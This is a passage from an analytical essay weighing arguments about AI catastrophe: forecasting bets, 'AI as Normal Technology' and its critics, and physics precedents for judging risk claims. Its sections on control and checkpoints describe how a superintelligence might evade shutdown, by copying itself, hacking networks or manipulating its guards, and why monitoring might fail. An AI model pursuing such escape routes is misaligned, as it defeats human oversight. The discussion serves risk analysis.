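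Outsiders thought deBoer was slightly more likely to win than lose. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, put deBoer's chance of winning at about 60%, but expected many or all of his benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years. Manifold traders put his chance at 61% in late February. DeBoer has to be right on all 17 conditions, so his odds can be this low even though the limits are wide enough that he could win with 17% unemployment. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, he would win only about 60% of the time. Shermer made the same point against catastrophe scenarios when he complained about their long chain of ifs.

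Most critics of the terms objected to the condition about occupational categories. deBoer didn't say how broadly he meant the term, and some official categories are so small that one could lose half its jobs without any dramatic effect on the economy. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer defended the 18% limit on unemployment by noting that Covid had pushed the rate to about 15% a few years earlier. He had found it hard to choose limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break. This weakens the bet as a test of his principle, because a pandemic or a war could make him lose even if AI remained ordinary.

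Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet whose terms were finalized on X in mid-August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. They put up $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner put up $240,000. At those stakes, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below 20%. Someone could therefore take MacAskill's side while thinking it will probably lose.

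Neither bet is directly about catastrophe. A normal economy in 2029 would be evidence against scenarios as fast as *AI 2027*, but not against one set in the 2040s. Betting on extinction is awkward because nobody could collect if it happened. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. If AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

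## AI as one more technology

DeBoer bets on a normal economy because big changes are rare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something similar, but they try to explain what holds new technologies back, so critics can ask which part of the explanation might not hold for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, and commentators have contrasted the two ever since.

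Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor. In September 2025 they published a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct readers who thought they were saying AI needed no attention. They expect AI to have large effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone, as cars and social media did. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that shapes its own future. A reviewer in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, admired the label as a catchphrase but expected people to misinterpret it.

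### Why inventions spread slowly

The essay divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: *invention*, *innovation*, *adoption* and *diffusion*. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, which spread through society, often after organizations and laws have changed to accommodate them. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from programming in which the language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and eventually extreme personalization. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* uses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of expecting a technology's economic effects as soon as it is invented.

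Some of the delay comes from caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes in testing were cases that someone had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

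Organizations also have to change before a technology raises productivity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* found similar problems with AI. Managers can't tell whether it will be profitable, few employees have the necessary skills, and firms underestimate how much of the business they will have to change.

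A technology can be widely adopted but lightly used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures are now old, but the distinction between adopting a tool and relying on it still applies.

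The outside world also slows innovation itself. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours because it could lose millions of games without causing harm. Self-driving cars also learn from practice, but they needed more than two decades because developers can't let them crash millions of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will stop improving. Many people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 became more sympathetic to their essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they had misunderstood it. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the essay either. This is consistent, but it also means that most news about AI can't count as evidence against their view.

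### The economists' version

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none raised the growth rate for long. Perhaps each new technology mainly replaced the fading gains from earlier ones, and AI will do the same. But the starting date favors this argument, because growth had already sped up by then. Incomes had barely grown for most of the preceding thousand years, so an economist who extrapolated from the past in 1750 would have failed to predict the industrial revolution.

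*Bottlenecks* are one reason to expect steady growth. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. The project still takes 10 hours, so it goes ten times faster, however brilliant the AI is. If AI can do a share *s* of the work in no time, the speed-up is at most

1/(1 − *s*).

The gain is limited to a factor of 2 if AI does half the work and 100 if it does 99%. Skeptics can point out that a few hard-to-automate tasks limit the overall gain. But the limit rises without bound as AI's share of the work approaches 100%, so the argument depends on AI remaining unable to do some essential tasks.

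*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reviews evidence that progress is already getting harder. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson suggest that slow innovation in some sectors holds back the sectors that depend on them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Economies have kept growing anyway, largely by employing more researchers. If AI can do research, it could add many more, so this finding doesn't clearly favor either side.

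In 2024 Acemoglu published the best-known pessimistic estimate of AI's economic effects, in a paper called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used a rule that the overall gain in productivity equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average saving there. His inputs were these:

- AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, weighted by wages.
- Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the total.
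- AI would cut labor costs on those tasks by about 27%, judging from early experiments with writers and customer-service staff. Since labor is only part of the cost, total costs would fall by about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn and later tasks would be harder.

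The calculation is transparent, but its inputs are dated. The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. In June 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other studies' numbers into the same framework and got 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. That November, economists at the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. A year later Anthropic, which sells AI models, estimated 1.8 points for labor productivity from 100,000 conversations with its own model, assuming the whole economy would adopt such models within ten years.

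Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of a wide range. Even the highest would only about double recent productivity growth, far short of the robot economy in *AI 2027*. But all of them estimate the effects of AI like that of 2023 to 2025 once people use it widely, and leave out the possibility that AI becomes much more capable. Acemoglu deliberately stopped at ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts.

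### Two failed forecasts

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think the dispute over AI's future is less technical than it looks. They identify three questions that divide the two sides, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics": whether a machine can be truly intelligent, and whether anyone could tell; how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology; and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall.

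They answer the third question with three imaginary worlds. In the first, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations can remove them, and technology stagnates. In the second, innovations keep pace with bottlenecks. In the third, each innovation makes the next one easier, which leads to runaway growth. Past data can't show which world comes next, because a curve that is about to level off can look exactly like one that will keep rising.

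People on both sides have misjudged growth curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, calculated that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of predictions like Adams's, fitted an S-shaped curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. It has since passed 90%. Modis had said that his forecast was only notional, and his error was much smaller than Adams's, but both men assumed that one family of curves describes how things grow.

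Transformationalists often rely on surveys of experts instead of trend curves. Fisher and Severini point out that the surveys in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably attracted respondents who were already interested in human-level AI. In one survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. The same selection bias could affect skeptics' polls of economists.

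Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who expects human-level AI soon has a lot to argue for, since she must defend a position on all three questions. They slightly overstate how much she must show. They say her view requires exponential progress, but steady progress would be enough if human-level AI is close. The first question also matters less for catastrophe than for philosophy. AlphaZero wins at chess whether or not it understands the game, and premise 1 only requires AI that surpasses people at the work that confers power.

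### The fastest adopters

In summer 2025 Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They object that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay studies the most careful users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Two days before they began writing, the social platform X released an update of its chatbot Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok offline and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

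They also think that people can use AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a question into ChatGPT between patients. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two studies must have measured different things. The camps disagree about how much AI is used now as well as about its future, and better measurements could at least settle the question of current use.

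The average user matters little in *AI 2027*, whose story depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know how to use AI, face few regulations, and have a strong incentive to use their newest model to build the next one. If this works well enough, each generation of AI speeds up the next (*recursive self-improvement*), and the resulting systems could help with the paperwork and politics that slow adoption elsewhere.

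AI companies have bottlenecks too. If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, AI that does everything else instantly makes them only ten times faster. They would still make a decade of progress in a year, so even if a bottleneck rules out an overnight leap, the next few years may not be ordinary. The essay predicts that automation of research will increase gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

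The reply is less convincing about driving. It notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the two decades that self-driving cars have taken, and future AI may need much less data. That may be so, but the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and she is still more likely to crash than her parents. Regulators accept that risk from a teenager, but they would want much better evidence of safety from a company with a million cars.

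Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better technical design can't remove them. For example, an AI that rewrites its own code would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. They also wrote in September 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving self-improvement. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

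### The bomb in a normal economy

Could AI still cause a catastrophe if the skeptics are right about diffusion and growth? In that case, offices might take thirty years to reorganize around AI, and incomes would keep rising by 2% a year.

Nuclear physics suggests that a technology can become catastrophically dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and less than seven years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States had about 25,000 warheads, but growth and energy statistics would have shown nothing unusual. Civilian nuclear power spread at the normal pace for a new technology, and in 1970 it still supplied less than 2% of the world's electricity.

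The atomic bomb required only one government that wanted it badly enough to skip the usual delays. It didn't have to diffuse through the economy, and no household or factory had to change its habits. A catastrophe scenario can also depend on a single adopter. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage while working inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a company that puts 300,000 copies of a model to work on its own research has deployed it, even if nobody else uses it. They also openly exclude military AI from their analysis because it is secret and works by different rules, which leaves out one of the most important adopters.

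Slow diffusion can itself be the problem. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), which uses the atomic bomb as its guiding metaphor, describes the risk that dangerous abilities will spread gradually from the big laboratories to many more people, which makes them harder for regulators to see. The paper doesn't present disaster as inevitable, but it shows that a catastrophe scenario doesn't require a sudden leap.

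oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but says that this isn't the question. The version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual effects that AI resembles past technologies. Rapid diffusion wouldn't show that AI is about to kill everyone either, since smartphones reached billions of people within about a decade and killed hardly anyone.

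Slow diffusion helps the skeptic if the danger comes from AI that runs power grids, armies and banks, because it gives people more time to find the AI's faults. That is a reason to doubt premise 4 (people fail to correct the system in time). Slow diffusion doesn't help if the danger comes from a single laboratory. To rule out catastrophe, the skeptic needs a further premise, that people can keep control of the most capable AI anywhere, even when its most reckless user is running it.

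Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their follow-up that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second. Many readers seem to have liked the economic argument best, so anyone who cites the essay as a reason not to fear AI should check which argument they are relying on.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they argue that greater capability is dangerous only if it gives AI power, and that too much power leads to a loss of control. They would rather keep AI from getting that power, whereas people who fear superintelligence usually assume AI will get it and try to make AI well-behaved.

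Most of the essay's methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before its release, monitors watch it afterward, and circuit breakers stop it when it passes a set limit. The rule of *least privilege* gives a program access only to what it needs for its task. Designers can make its actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. The essay doesn't propose having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them. It predicts that supervising AI will become a growing part of many people's jobs.

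According to the essay, companies will want this control because unreliable AI is bad for business. In self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive launch and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets fail, regulators can step in, as they did with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aircraft.

Steamboats are a less reassuring example than they seem. Exploding boilers killed thousands of Americans before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Society learned to control the technology by studying its disasters, which is possible only if people survive them. Under premise 5 (the result is irreversible), people might not get that chance with AI. The history of safety regulation is therefore evidence against catastrophe only if the early AI accidents are small and people learn enough from them.

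The claim about control also depends on how capable AI gets. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be much better than people *who are using AI*. They consider chess an exception because computers win there by speed. They think trained people already do most real tasks nearly as well as chance allows, and they make two testable predictions: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, no AI can persuade the people guarding it to let it out. In their follow-up, they state that their arguments start from the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

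The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should be at the human level. It says that someone who saw the fastest human run 25 miles an hour shouldn't conclude that light travels at the same speed. Forecasting has improved within living memory, as researchers identified superforecasters and learned to combine their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this progress supports their view, because people improved by using better tools and can use AI as well. But a person who only passes on the AI's answer isn't much of a check on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people already add nothing to the AI's answers in chess.

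The AI Futures Project agrees that methods like monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level. For anything smarter, it compares the essay's plan to defending yourself against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, with a good password. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security, but they still worry that their own employees might be spies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, similarly treats control and alignment as separate problems. An aligned AI will still behave well if people lose control of it, but a plan that relies on control alone leaves them unprotected if they lose control of a misaligned one.

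Both sides could cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the ordinary measures they recommend might well have prevented it, since the usual safeguards were off, according to Melanie Mitchell. Their critics could answer that one of the world's leading AI companies didn't apply those measures properly.

### Chances to step in

Even if AI is difficult to control, people might get several chances to stop before they lose control. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Steven Pinker made the argument most briefly with his advice, "don't build one", about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer.

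A longer version appeared in the magazine Noema in 2023, by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would therefore want to keep them alive, much as people need plants for oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many opportunities to reconsider before building one. Governments could also refuse to give it control of weapons. Eric Schmidt's old question about turning the computers off, which Shermer quoted, adds a last checkpoint. (Schmidt has changed his mind since. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though mainly because of people who might misuse it.)

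Swoboda and colleagues write the argument out as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

They conclude, on the argument's behalf, that people are able to prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

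They doubt that the remaining checkpoints would stop a superintelligence once it exists. In their view, it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people with convincing fakes, and hack into military networks that nobody had given it access to. It could copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so entangled in power grids and banks that turning it off would itself be a disaster. However, this reply depends largely on the definition of a superintelligence, and it won't persuade someone who, like Buterin, expects the defenders to have powerful AI of their own.

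Richards and his colleagues are also right that an AI would need people for a while. The same is true in *AI 2027*, where the AI spares humanity until robots can run the economy. Richards and his colleagues disagree with *AI 2027* about whether people would object to a build-up that was making them rich.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but it has two weaknesses. It requires people to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, but new abilities have sometimes surprised developers, who still understand little about how their models work. It also requires everyone capable of building such a system to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. The stakes were low then, and clearer evidence of danger might produce more cooperation, but companies might also find it harder to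 stop once more money was involved.

The argument shows at most that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, and most of those who warn of one agree, or they wouldn't bother. It is a reason not to expect a catastrophe only if there is also evidence that people will act to prevent one. People phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they also could have chosen not to build nuclear weapons, and nine countries now have them.

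### Preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make *resilience* their main defense, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. For example, criminals can write fraudulent emails with any AI, so it makes more sense to improve spam filters and browser warnings than to build a model that refuses to write email. They prefer this approach to drastic measures against superintelligence because they think those measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

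Other researchers recommend resilience for different reasons. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that well-aligned systems can still do harm through their interactions with each other and with institutions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends two kinds of resilience. The first would keep the worst incidents recoverable. The second would prepare society to manage without critical systems when it has to shut them down, which would make Schmidt's off switch more usable. But nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience has to work before or during a catastrophe.

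The case against drastic measures depends partly on how seriously one should take the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in their sense, because more research won't settle whether it will happen.

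The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction is valid. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also recalls that in early 2020 some people considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about, because the virus would still have to spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. Covid is a convenient example for the group, as it admits, and the asteroid YR4 is convenient for the other side. Astronomers pointed telescopes at YR4 while its risk was uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a major goal. The two sides still disagree about how much to restrict AI companies in the meantime.

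### What the two camps agree on

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the magazine Asterisk, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini helped organize the statement. Both groups agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment is an unsolved problem, and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. They support transparency and outside audits of AI companies, and they want governments to watch for any company that secretly uses AI to accelerate its own research.

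Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until what both call strong AGI, roughly a system that can do almost everything human experts do without the strange failures of existing models. They agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. This is a considerable concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay had said that AI was best thought of as a normal technology for as far ahead as anyone could usefully plan. The AI 2027 team concedes in return that strong AGI may not arrive this decade.

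## What a refutation of a doom scenario contains

In the 1940s physicists examined whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and around 2000 they examined whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Both times they worked out an answer and wrote down reasons that their colleagues could check. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, but these two answers provide a standard for judging both the people who write AI catastrophe scenarios and their critics.

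### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough react and release energy. If a bomb made some of the air hot enough for this, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer went to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb wouldn't produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the bomb went off in July 1945.

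Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument a year later in a classified report, LA-602. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but the air also loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays that mostly escape without heating the air nearby. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. They called the ratio of loss to gain the *safety factor*. If it is above 1, the fire dies out.

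Where a number was unknown, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used one that made a fire more likely. For example, it assumed that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows, and that every reaction releases as much energy as possible. The safety factor, which is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it shrank as the air got hotter and fell to 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. Only bombs far bigger than any then planned could come close to the dangerous range. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would pick up extra energy from the electrons on their way out, which would cool the air even faster.

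The three physicists still mentioned a "distant probability" that the fire could spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the missing measurements, and nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the young physicists who took the measurements weren't directly told their purpose.

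LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe. Compton gave one in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in LA-602 that would produce such a number, and in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Bethe suggested Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe also thought it was far too large. The safety factor is more useful than Compton's number because it shows how wrong the inputs would have to be before the conclusion failed.

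### Cosmic rays and colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself, or a bubble of altered vacuum that would spread through the universe and destroy it. CERN asked five physicists to review these risks.

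The main argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was historical. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some of these collisions release more energy than the collider's do. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the required energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, a billion on the Sun, and 10³¹ in the visible universe, and the Earth, the Sun and the stars still exist.

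The cosmic ray argument is the same kind of argument as Lewis's list of panics, but it is much better. A cosmic ray hitting the atmosphere is nearly the same physical event as a collision in the LHC, whereas coffee has little in common with superintelligence except that people worried about both. There are also far more trials. Laplace's rule gives a 2% chance that the next prophecy comes true after 50 have failed, but practically no chance that the next trial is catastrophic after 10³¹ harmless ones.

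The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions doesn't quite show that the LHC's collisions are safe. A cosmic ray hits something that is standing still, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving fast, and an uncharged black hole might fly straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

Ellis and his colleagues closed the gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too, and the black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago. Astronomers can see many old ones. But not all of these stars count as evidence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that a neutron star's magnetic field can slow incoming cosmic rays until they hit with less energy than the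 LHC's protons. White dwarfs are less dense, and some have strong fields of their own, so the argument relies on white dwarfs that are dense enough and have weak enough fields.

Most people who compare AI to electricity or the railways stop once they have found a similarity. They don't ask how AI differs from those earlier cases, or look for other cases that cover the difference.

The evidence from stars matters only if two other arguments for safety fail. First, physicists expect such tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly, although nobody has observed this. Second, any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and they would already have consumed it if they were dangerous.

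The observer selection effect makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seems. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence because a distant one could be destroyed without killing anyone on Earth. But that evidence doesn't help with the vacuum bubble, which would leave no observers anywhere it reached. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble arrived. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

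### The chance that the refutation is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but physicists make mistakes much more often than that.

Physicists made mistakes when they assessed whether an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could destroy the Earth. Its safety report overlooked the observer selection effect, and the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this. The first version of the report also said that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists withdrew that remark after Kent objected. A second group calculated an upper limit of one in 50 million over ten years and concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.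 Kent pointed out that the same limit would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Even over ten years, it allows up to 120 expected deaths (six billion people divided by 50 million).

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including such mistakes. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

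P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The formula's first term is then about one in a billion and its second is one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

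The chance of a serious flaw in a refutation is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. One safety argument for the American collider had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. In 1954, Los Alamos designers made a serious mistake by leaving out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

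The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. People often give bad arguments for true conclusions. For example, the American collider's safety report was flawed, but the estimated risk was still tiny after correction. Ord and his colleagues admit that nobody really knows what number to use. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is safe can be perfect. They answer that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous.

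The formula is useful for AI because arguments about AI are much less reliable than those in physics. Suppose a critic has an argument that, if sound, shows an AI catastrophe is impossible. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is 2%, which is much lower than 10% but not zero. A second, equally good and independent argument would lower the risk to 0.4%, because both would have to fail. Two arguments that share an assumption, such as that superintelligence is impossible, reduce the risk much less.

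### Six tests

The physicists' answers suggest six questions to ask about any attempt to refute a catastrophe scenario:

1. Does the critic name the premise she rejects? Konopinski, Marvin and Teller denied that burning air gains energy faster than it loses it.
2. Does she give a mechanism that makes the premise false? Theirs was the X-rays.
3. If she argues from history, does she justify her reference class? Ellis and his colleagues explained how cosmic rays differ from the LHC's beams and found stars that cover the difference.
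4. Does she state a probability? LA-602 fails this test, although its safety factor does some of the same work.
5. Does she say what would change her mind? The argument against strangelets relied on a model of how particles form in very hot matter. Ellis and his colleagues said that the LHC's first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough for a first test of it.
6. Does she answer the strongest version of the scenario? The CERN reviewers granted their opponents stable, uncharged black holes, which known physics doesn't allow, and showed that the Earth would survive those too.

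A critic can fail several of these tests and still be right, but the more she passes, the easier it is for others to check whether she is.

Gary Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, in response to Coxon's CNN interview with Anderson Cooper. Marcus defends Coxon against false rumors about his career and agrees that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He mainly objects to the last step of the scenario, in which a superintelligence that wants power kills every human. He says that he has never seen anyone explain this step well, and that the people who predict it underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

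The table applies the tests to his post, to James Lewis's CSIS list of past panics, and to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Test | Lewis's list | Marcus's post | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a premise | No | Yes: a superintelligence could kill everyone | Yes: AI will far surpass people who use AI, and they will lose control of it |
| Gives a mechanism | No | In outline: people are resourceful and wars are hard to win | Yes: slow diffusion, audits, limited access |
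| Justifies the reference class | No: it mixes famines, pandemics and zombies | In part: he compares a takeover to a war | Mostly: it explains what slowed electricity, but leaves out military AI |
| States a probability | No | Flatly rejects extinction by 2030 | No: calls the risk "speculative" |
| Says what would change the author's mind | No | By implication: a good account of how everyone dies | Yes: for example, AI that beats trained teams at forecasting |
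| Answers the strongest version | No | Takes on the best account he knows, a 2025 book | In part: a follow-up replies to critics |

Lewis could keep his examples and improve his argument by naming something that might protect people from AI the way better wheat and rice protected them from famine. That would give him a mechanism, and he would probably have to name a premise as well.

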